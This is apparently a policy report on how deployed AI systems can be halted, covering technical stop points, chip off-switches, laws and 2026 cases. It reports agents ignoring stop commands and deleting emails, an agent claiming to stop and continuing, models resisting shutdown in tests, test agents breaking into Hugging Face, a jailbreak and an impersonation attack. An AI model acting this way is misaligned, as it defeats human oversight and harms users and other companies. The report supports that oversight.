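Many trains now have a vigilance control, which requires the driver to make a new response at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. A study for the official inquiry concluded that one would have prevented the Waterfall accident. The investigators still would not rely on it as a complete substitute for the pedal, because a train could reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest warning cycle. Any default triggered by silence comes after a delay, because silence takes time to detect.

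### When stopping is the wrong default

Japan's national railway required trains to stop if they caught fire, even inside a tunnel. On 6 December 1969 a fire broke out on a sleeper train with about 500 people aboard in the nearly 14-kilometre Hokuriku Tunnel. The driver judged it dangerous to stop there and kept going while the crew fought the fire and moved passengers away from it. He stopped 300 metres beyond the exit, firefighters put the fire out, and nobody was hurt. *The study of evacuation of trains in case of fire* (Hisamune and Nakayama, 2015) reports that the railway punished him for breaking the rule.

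On 6 November 1972 a dining car caught fire in the same tunnel. This time the driver obeyed the rule and stopped the train, more than five kilometres from the entrance, at 1:13 in the morning. The crew could not put out the fire or uncouple all of the burning section, and by the time they tried to drive out, the power had failed. Carbon monoxide killed 30 people, and another 714 were injured. Hisamune and Nakayama estimate that the train could have left the tunnel in five to ten minutes, and they list the earlier punishment among the reasons the crew followed the rule.

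Nakao's *Train Fire in Hokuriku Tunnel* records that the railway then reversed its instructions, so that a burning train that could still move was to leave the tunnel before stopping. The railway also withdrew the 1969 driver's punishment. Mass Transit's *Sapporo* reports that Japan's successor railway companies all tell drivers to reach a safer place in an emergency rather than stop in a tunnel or on a bridge.

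The 1972 stop was dangerous partly because nobody could reverse it once the power had gone. A default that triggers when the holder is absent should, where possible, leave people able to change what the system does next. Many uncrewed spacecraft do this with a timer that resets each time a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft stays on and either tries a backup receiver or enters a protective mode and waits for instructions.

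A purchasing agent that lost contact with the manufacturer could likewise stop placing new orders but keep paying for goods already on the way, so that suppliers did not cancel deliveries the factory needed. If the payments were the problem, though, this default would let the harm continue. The manufacturer would have to decide in advance which activities stop at each stage of a purchase, much as the Soyuz engineers did for each phase of a launch, because the person who could otherwise decide would be out of reach.

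## Where a deployed AI system can be halted

On a Soyuz pad, one signal from the Launch Director triggers the whole escape. The furniture manufacturer's purchasing agent has no equivalent signal. Someone could end its current task, cancel its passwords, shut down its program, cut off its access to the model or suspend the computers it runs on, but different companies control these points. Perez counts at least six of them, including the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at any one leaves something running elsewhere.

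### Telling the model to stop

The agent's model only writes requests, and the program carries them out. The program then returns the result to the model for the next step, and this repeats until the task ends. Perez argues that people can halt the agent at the program, because it is conventional software that they can stop regardless of what the model produces.

A typed "stop" usually just adds to the text the model reads next, without acting on the program itself. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs Meta's work on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, connected her inbox to an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a model access to email and other tools. By her account, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had told the agent to ask before acting, but the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long conversation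 to save space. The agent carried on despite repeated commands to stop, and she reportedly had to end the program on the computer that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

A model can also say it is stopping and then continue. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tested OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. One agent, Ash, said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, and then answered the next person who wrote to it. Ash had no way to mute a conversation or halt its own processing, so the program kept passing it new messages.

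Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a halt switch should not depend on the model's cooperation. A switch in the program meets this condition only if the model cannot use the program to change the switch. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights on their machines. If a manufacturer set up its purchasing agent that way, putting the switch in the program would offer much less protection.

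### Ending a single task

The most precise halt ends one task and leaves the rest of the agent's work alone. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which uses "harness" for the program around a model, specifies that once the program accepts such a stop, it must not start any new tool or send any new request to the model. It must also stop any helper agents working on parts of the task and withdraw open requests for human approval. Otherwise, a manager could stop a varnish order and a colleague could release it an hour later by clicking "approve" on the leftover request.

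The tests in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* covered these functions and found defects. When a stop closed an approval request, the program wrongly reported to the model that someone had denied it. If the manufacturer later restarted the agent, the model would act as if a person had rejected the varnish. One stop test also failed once in ten grouped runs, and the testers never found the cause. Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the failure shows why the manufacturer needs a second way to stop the agent.

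*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents on the market and found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four had no documented stop even though they carry out tasks autonomously. They may have an undocumented one, but that would not help an employee looking for it in an emergency. On some business platforms, the customer's only options are to stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Stopping a doubtful varnish order there might also stop the agent that answers customers, which gives staff a reason to hesitate.

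The manufacturer's staff are the natural people to hold this switch because they can see the orders themselves and know how much varnish the factory uses. But they can only catch a problem if they are watching, and they probably aren't watching on a Friday evening.

### Cancelling passwords and permissions

The program needs passwords and digital keys to act on anything outside itself. The manufacturer can cancel these one at a time, so it could stop new orders while letting payments for earlier ones continue. The bank and the suppliers can also block the program's access to their own systems, so the bank could stop payments even if it couldn't reach anyone at the factory.

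Revoking a credential doesn't always remove the power it gave. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which an agent leaves a message in a queue on another company's system and makes a reservation there. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's key and sees its program exit. Everything appears to have stopped, but the other company has already accepted the message, so its system can still turn the reservation into a purchase.

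Zhu and Wang tested versions of this case in software, without real suppliers. When they only cancelled the task, or only stopped issuing new authority, the scheduled action still went through. When they also put a block at the point where the action would take effect, the system rejected the action. A handful of runs can't show how often late actions happen in real businesses, but they do show that the block has to be in the supplier's system, which must refuse orders that rely on the cancelled authority. If a supplier can't confirm that it has refused such an order, Zhu and Wang would record the result as "indeterminate" rather than assume that the halt worked.

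Linking credentials in a chain lets a system revoke more of them at once. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which cancelling the original permission invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of helper agents, without relying on the agent to cooperate. This could stop work that should continue, for example if the factory's maintenance department used the same price-comparison helper under a separate permission. Zhu and Wang would let the helper carry on only after the system had formally switched it to the maintenance department's permission.

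*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's active session, from removing the agent's identity. After revocation alone, the agent may still be registered and other systems may still trust it. This is convenient if the manufacturer wants to restart the agent an hour later, but dangerous if an attacker has taken it over.

### Shutting down the program or cutting off the model

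If the manufacturer can't tell which task or password is the problem, it can shut down the server the agent runs on. This stops all the agent's tasks, but work already queued elsewhere continues, and someone or something may restart the agent on another machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a partial remedy in OpenShell, software from the chip company NVIDIA that confines an agent to a closed-off environment. Restarting the environment invalidates the old credentials, and deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming.

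NVIDIA also states that Sentry, its hardware design for monitoring agents from outside the machines they run on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted boundary. That would be faster than any person, but it wouldn't stop the excess varnish order, because an agent that orders too much from an approved supplier stays within its boundary.

The developer can act remotely by refusing the manufacturer's requests to the model. From the next request onwards, the agent has no new decisions to carry out, though the program may still complete actions the model has already requested. It may also switch to a backup model from another company if the manufacturer has arranged one. This is still the nearest equivalent to the Soyuz ground command, because it works without anyone at the factory having to act.

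The developer can see much less of the danger than Shumilin could in 1983, because a request for 4,000 litres doesn't show how much varnish the factory needs or already has. The developer can more easily notice a pattern across many customers, such as a fault that makes agents everywhere confuse drums with litres. It might then have to stop the model for everyone, and a false halt would stop work at thousands of firms that had no problem.

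The program and the model usually run on computers belonging to different firms, often cloud companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company can suspend a customer's account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and lists this among those that companies can use now. Cloud companies know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI model training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. But this is far from knowing what an agent is buying, so the cloud company would normally have to rely on somebody else's warning. A suspended customer can also move to another provider, and suspension cannot stop a firm that runs its AI on its own computers.

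Cutting the electricity is cruder still. Perez notes that it may corrupt the logs people need to work out what happened, while leaving all the orders in place.

The table compares these points, along with a proposed switch inside the chips. The speeds are rough estimates, counted from the moment somebody decides to act.

| Point of halt | Who can reach it | Speed | What stops | What keeps running | Who else is affected | What the holder can see |
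|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | The manufacturer's staff | Seconds | New steps in that task | Orders already sent, jobs queued elsewhere | Almost nobody | The orders, the stock and the agent's log |
| Accounts and credentials | The manufacturer; the bank and suppliers for their own systems | Seconds to hours | Actions that need the cancelled credential | The model, the program, work that others have accepted | Other agents that share the credential | Activity on the account |
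| Operator's deployment | The manufacturer | Seconds to minutes | Every task the program handles | Queued work, and the model for other customers | Every department that uses the program | The whole purchasing operation |
| Developer's hosted model | The developer | From the next request | New decisions by the model | The program, and actions already requested | One customer or all of them | Requests to the model, where contracts allow |
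| Cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | Everything on that account | Anything on other computers | Everyone who relies on the account | Chip use, power and data traffic |
| Chip (proposed) | Whoever issues the chip's licences | Days | Everything on the chip | Older chips without the switch | Everyone who uses the chip | Very little about the work itself |

Further down the table, a halt generally affects more people, and its holder knows less about what the agent is doing. The manufacturer can see that an order is wrong but can stop only its own agent. A cloud company could stop the agents of hundreds of businesses but couldn't tell which businesses had a problem.

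### Models that the developer has released

The developer can cut off the purchasing agent only because the model runs on the developer's computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Anyone can download these weights and run the open-weight model on their own machines. If the manufacturer did this, its program would send requests to a computer in the factory, and the developer could neither see nor refuse them.

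Ansari points out that nobody, including the developer, can recall or patch open weights after release, and that people can remove or forge the data showing where a copy came from. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works for everyone who keeps it. Another company that offers the same model as a paid service can cut off its own customers, but they can move to a different host or download the weights themselves.

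This has one advantage for the manufacturer, because the developer can no longer stop the factory's purchasing by mistake or over a fee dispute. But the manufacturer also loses the only outside party that could have stopped new decisions over a weekend when its own staff were unreachable. It could replace part of that protection by giving another firm access to the program, or by asking its bank to hold unusually large payments until someone at the factory confirms them.

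### Switches inside the chips

A switch built into the chips could in principle halt an open-weight model on a privately owned computer. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes adding thousands of small circuits to each AI chip, each controlling part of the chip's work. Each circuit keeps an allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit stops the part it controls, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

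To raise its allowance, a circuit generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. If the circuit finds the signature valid, it adds to its allowance. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. To defeat the switch, someone would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of the area of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

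This is a loss-of-signal default, like the dead man's pedal on a train. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. As with other such defaults, a broken connection has the same effect as a decision to halt. Petrie would therefore make each licence last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore communication, but this also delays a real halt. If licences lasted four days and the authoriser decided to stop a busy chip at a random moment, the chip would run for another two days on average.

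So the switch would be nearly useless against a purchasing agent that was ordering drums of varnish. Petrie designed it to counter the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The circuits count operations but cannot detect what the operations are for, so withholding a licence would stop everything on the chip. Petrie's proposal leaves licences limited to particular models or approved kinds of work to future research.

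Hardware off-switches are technically plausible but have no working prototype yet, according to Ansari. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop this kind of mechanism, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Older chips would keep working without a switch during those five and a half to eight years. A design flaw could also disable chips in legitimate use, and if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups of the keys in several places to guard against this.

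Petrie does not settle who should issue the licences, though domestic regulators and groups of countries are among the options. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to disabling chips remotely is political, because a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, would gain power over everyone who imports chips. One proposed solution is to require several governments to approve each licence. But if every government must approve each renewal, any one of them can halt a chip by refusing or failing to reply. Like other rules that let any one party order a halt, this would bring a high rate of false halts. Requiring only a majority would avoid this.

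### Checking who gives the order

Every additional person who can stop the agent is another person a stranger can impersonate. In one test that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who did not own Ash asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the request to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed his display name on Discord, the chat service, to "Chris". In the same channel, this failed because Ash detected that his permanent Discord user ID hadn't changed.

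The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation. This time it accepted him as Chris. It followed his instructions to delete the files that held its memory, settings and records of past conversations, and it let him reassign administrative access. Shapira and colleagues report that it also complied with an order to shut down the system, but the screenshot they published shows it only beginning to prepare a shutdown. Perez treats the case as one of an agent obeying too readily, the opposite of resistance.

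Shapira and colleagues suggest fixing this by putting the owner's permanent number in the agent's instructions, but they warn that this works only on Discord and that an agent used across several services may have no such number to check. It also leaves the checking to the model. Perez argues that the identity check, the authority check and the means of stopping should all operate independently of the agent. The manufacturer's program could do this by accepting a halt only from someone who has logged in, before the model reads anything.

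Identity and authority need separate checks, because a caller might really work for the developer and still have no right to freeze the manufacturer's payments. The 1983 Soyuz code word partly combined the two checks, since the officers expected to hear it from particular people.

Strict checks also cause missed halts. Perez imagines an AI agent that lets a kitchen oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. A warehouse worker who watched a fourth lorry of varnish arrive would be similarly stuck if only the purchasing manager had a login. Vostok's designers faced this problem with the code lock on Gagarin's controls, so they put the code in an envelope in the cabin.

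The manufacturer could require less proof for a pause than for actions that are harder to undo. In Ash's case, a stranger who only paused the agent would have done little damage. The serious harm came from deleting the files and handing over control. So the manufacturer could let any employee on site pause new orders with a button, but require a verified login to delete records, change who is in charge or restart the agent. Some pauses would be mistakes, and a resentful employee might press the button repeatedly, so the program should record who pressed it and alert a manager who can restart the agent.

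## Who has the legal power to halt an AI system

The furniture manufacturer can switch off its purchasing agent whenever it likes because it owns the agent, and the developer can usually cut off a customer under their contract. Neither needs a statute to do this, but legislation matters when the party that could halt a system would rather keep it running, or when an external overseer wants to halt someone else's system.

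### The EU AI Act

The Act's main halting duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that orders varnish is probably not in this category. If the manufacturer also used an AI system to sort job applications, that system would count as high-risk.

Article 14(4)(e) would require the developer of the hiring system to give its overseers a way to stop it. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 14* qualifies this duty. Developers must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible", and they may leave some measures for the operator to put in place. Perez adds that no public authority has any right to use the stop function.

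Under the same article, when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or another bodily feature, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the operator acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt. This rule requires agreement to proceed, whereas the two Soyuz officers had to agree to halt. If one of the two people is absent, the operator has to wait, which is usually safer than being unable to halt.

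Under Article 26(5), which covers the operator, the manufacturer would have to monitor its hiring system and suspend it if it had reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions. It would also have to tell the developer or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products comply with the law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces a further rule that, in a serious incident, an operator that cannot reach the developer must follow the reporting rules that normally bind the developer. This only partly deals with an incapacitated switch holder, because the operator takes over the reporting but gains no power over the developer's computers.

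The operator also judges for itself whether the risk exists, by monitoring the system against the developer's instructions. Perez points out that the Act gives the operator no independent means of finding dangers. A manufacturer using a hiring system that rejected older applicants might never have "reason to consider" that anything was wrong.

Under Article 20, the developer must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act. If the manufacturer put its own name on the hiring system or modified it substantially, the manufacturer would become the "provider" under the Act and take on this duty. It would then be responsible for disabling a system that might still run on the original developer's computers. The original developer would have to cooperate and give it technical access, but mainly to help prove that the system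 complies with the Act.

Under Articles 79 to 82 of the Act, if an authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must itself restrict or recall the system. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

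Most of these powers concern whether a company may sell a system. They also cover running systems, because the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system already in use. So an authority can have the hiring system switched off, but the process could take weeks.

The European Commission has the power to halt general-purpose models, such as the one behind the purchasing agent. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

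The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### South Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korean officials have a more direct power. Under a 2020 law, the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may ask the company that operates or developed a system to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to.

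Any agency head can act alone, so one absent minister would not prevent a halt. Perez doubts that the arrangement would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no agency has the job of using it. The power could go unused even though many people may use it, as happened with the escalator button near Boston.

An AI system may also lack a shutdown function, because the Minister of Science and ICT can only recommend that companies install one. An agency could therefore demand a shutdown that the company has no built-in way to carry out. The Soyuz engineers of 1966 had the opposite problem, because they had a radio command for an abort but no agreed reasons for using it.

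South Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, also lets the minister order a company to stop or correct any breach of its safety duties that an investigation finds, and fine the company if it disobeys. These duties include responding to safety accidents and assigning people to oversee high-impact systems, but not maintaining a way to shut a system down. The Act mentions the older law's emergency shutdown function only to fund research into implementing it, which suggests that the function is far from ready.

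Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency can require a suspension without waiting to see whether they do. Chinese regulators can also suspend AI services, but mainly to control the information those services produce.

### Existing powers in the United States

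The United States has no federal statute on halting AI systems. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government access to powerful models before release but expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. That month, the government used an export-control directive to restrict two Anthropic models.

State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to halt the model.

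Regulators of particular industries can do more. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash involving its flight-control software, before anyone had established the cause. China and the European regulator had already done so. The aircraft could fly again only after specified repairs. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

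The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models trained on pictures the company had collected without proper consent. The agency had to rely on Everalbum's sworn statement that the models were gone, because outsiders cannot easily check for copies.

Courts can also overturn a regulator's halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the U.S. government banned deep-water drilling for six months. A federal court blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government then replaced the ban with another that had the same effect. A regulator that halted an AI model for thousands of customers because a few had misused it could expect a similar challenge.

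### California's failed shutdown bills

California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training, the model itself, and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The duty would not have covered copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, because the developer would not control them.

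A narrower bill, the PAUSE Act of 2026, would have made a companion chatbot automatically stop responding to a user who expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator employed by the chatbot company reviewed the conversation and decided to restart it. The bill also failed. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the company to end a conversation.

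### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill now before Congress, would give a federal official power over a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

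The bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It applies only if the company also offers the technology to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this might exempt a new model in its first year, since it would have earned nothing the year before. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close that gap, because the bill requires the Secretary to update these definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

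The Secretary could order a halt after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which need not involve any damage, include a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The Secretary could therefore act before a disaster, but not merely on suspicion that one was coming.

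The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a problem the bill addresses. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began in a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The sponsors could argue that agents attacking another company's computers are no longer part of a test. The model's unreleased status would still be a problem for that argument, because the bill covers technology that a company makes available to others.

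A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance by audit or inspection. Perez finds no comparable step in the EU rules, under which the parties notify one another but nobody has to confirm that a system has stopped.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. So if the official who ordered the halt became unreachable, the system would stay off unless a court intervened. This protects against a missed halt but could prolong a false one. To limit that harm, the department would have to consider milder measures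 when it wrote the rules, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to a backup.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when he will join the House Democratic leadership. If it does not pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

The table sets out who can act under the main rules, including the bill, and what happens if that party does not.

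| Rule | Who halts the system | What must happen first | If that party does not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26(5), not yet in application | Operator | It has reason to think that the system presents a risk | An authority can order a correction or recall |
| EU, Article 20, not yet in application | Developer | It has reason to think that the system breaches the Act | An authority can order a correction or recall |
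| EU, Article 79 | Company, on an authority's order | The authority finds a risk and a breach | The authority restricts or recalls the system |
| EU, Article 93 | Developer, at the Commission's request | The Commission judges it necessary | The Commission can fine the developer |
| South Korea, emergency shutdown | Company, at the request of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Another agency can ask |
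| South Korea, corrective order | Company, on the minister's order | An investigation finds a breach | The company faces a fine |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Company, on the Secretary's order | The Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred | The company faces fines of up to $20 million a day |

In every row, a company has to carry out the halt. An overseer can order a halt, or fine or sue the company, but none of these rules gives the overseer its own switch like the range safety officer's.

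### Perez's survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, standards and voluntary frameworks on AI and found a binding requirement to stop a system or service in only seven. These are the EU AI Act, the two South Korean Acts, Vietnam's law, two sets of Chinese rules, and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

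Seven out of forty is misleadingly low. Thirteen of the forty are the companion-chatbot laws, which closely resemble one another, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. At least ten more are voluntary principles, standards or company promises, which could not contain a binding requirement. Perez also left out laws on particular activities, such as the rules that let Texas suspend a self-driving vehicle's authorisation, and he does not claim to have covered every country.

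Of the seven, only the EU Act, South Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, blocking its output or ending a customer's right to use it. None of the forty provides for a halt at several points at once. If an authority had the purchasing agent's model withdrawn, nobody would have a duty to stop the program from completing orders the model had already requested.

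### What developers have promised

Perez also concludes that no frontier developer (a company building the most capable models) has a framework that provides for halting a model that is already running. The three safety frameworks he read concern earlier decisions. Anthropic's provides for delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, Google DeepMind's for withholding a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, and OpenAI's for halting further development at its highest danger level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Microsoft's 2022 general AI standard goes a little further, listing discontinuing a system as one option if evidence shows that the system is unfit for its purpose.

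This sample is too small for a claim about all frontier developers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published frontier safety policies, and Perez covers the policies of only three. For Microsoft, he used the 2022 standard instead of its separate framework for frontier models.

The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (30 June 2026) of Elon Musk's xAI, one of the companies he left out, includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" among the dangers it assesses. Assessing that danger is a weaker commitment than promising to stop a running model.

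xAI's phrase also appears in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter commit themselves to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its risks are unacceptable. This covers models already on the market, so a signatory has promised much of what Perez finds missing from the companies' own frameworks. But the developer decides what is acceptable, and its fees depend on the model staying available.

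### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code 1,400 incidents from a May 2026 copy of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He settled their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand or by his own judgement, then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

The resulting figure of 80 percent without a stop (972 of the remaining 1,213) overstates how often people missed a chance to halt a system. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 counts as having no stop, although it happened too fast for anyone to order one. A catalogue of harms is also less likely to include halts that prevented harm altogether.

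In the other 241 incidents, someone or something stopped the system. Companies stopped it in 76, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Automatic triggers stopped it in only 32, though they started two of the three Soyuz aborts with a crew aboard.

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 systems that kept going, a stop was available but nobody used it. The other 632 could have been stopped in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

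| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

The high legal shares depend heavily on one coding rule. Perez told both models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. If all 331 counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share across all types of harm would fall from 80 percent to about 28 percent. Perez acknowledges that many of these cases could be classified either way, since no one can reliably screen out such content in advance.

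The models also gave the same answer only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had matched, he changed their answer in five. The contrast between physical and other harms is plausible, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

People stopped autonomous systems in 32 percent of incidents, more often than other kinds, and stopped the least autonomous in 18 percent. In some incidents nobody stopped an autonomous system because it lacked a stop that it could have had. In 30 of these cases the technical means was missing, and in five the legal authority was. Most of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots. Only six were software agents like the manufacturer's, too few to show whether a purchasing agent is more likely to lack a working switch or somebody with the right to use it.

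## Three halts of AI systems in 2026

Three cases from 2026 help explain how people came to halt AI systems, or why they delayed, which a count of incidents cannot do. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

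| | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's test agents | Waymo's cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw the danger | A partner company, which told the government | OpenAI's on-call staff saw early signs; Hugging Face saw the attack | People at a road closure, probably including highway patrol officers |
| Who decided | The US Commerce Department | Hugging Face for its own systems, OpenAI for the agents | California, then Waymo for other states |
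| Who had a working switch | Anthropic | Each company, for its own computers | Waymo |
| How long it took | Hours from the order | About two days at Hugging Face; about three weeks from OpenAI's June alert | Waymo's wider pause followed the state's order of 11 November |
| How much stopped | Both models, for everyone | The tests, then every use of the main model | Driverless freeway rides, but not city ones |
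| Terms of return | More safeguards and more cooperation with the government | The main model stays locked away; other work returns under closer monitoring | The state must lift its bar; Waymo decides elsewhere |

Anthropic's models and Waymo's cars were in public use, but OpenAI's agents were still being tested, without some of the safeguards in the customer versions. The OpenAI case is therefore better evidence of how a developer notices and stops problems than of how often deployed agents cause them.

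### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department cited national security and ordered the company to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. The wording comes from Anthropic, but *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

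Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had the authority to give the order but no switch of its own, and Anthropic's switch was too crude to carry it out precisely. A furniture manufacturer in Ohio whose purchasing agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent on a Friday evening, even though the order was not aimed at American users and there was nothing wrong with the agent's purchases.

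The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated one. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

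According to Anthropic, a tester had found a narrow jailbreak that got the model to identify a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. The company said that the government had known about them before Fable 5's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

If Anthropic was right, the halt prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Fable 5 came back with a single added filter, designed to block one technique for discovering vulnerabilities, which gives Anthropic's version some support. But a small repair does not prove that the danger was small, since the Soyuz abort of 2018 began with one deformed ball joint. If Amazon was the partner, it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, because it had invested in Anthropic. The halt probably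 went further than the danger required, but if Sacks's account of the government's request is accurate, Anthropic could have avoided the halt by adding the filter when first asked.

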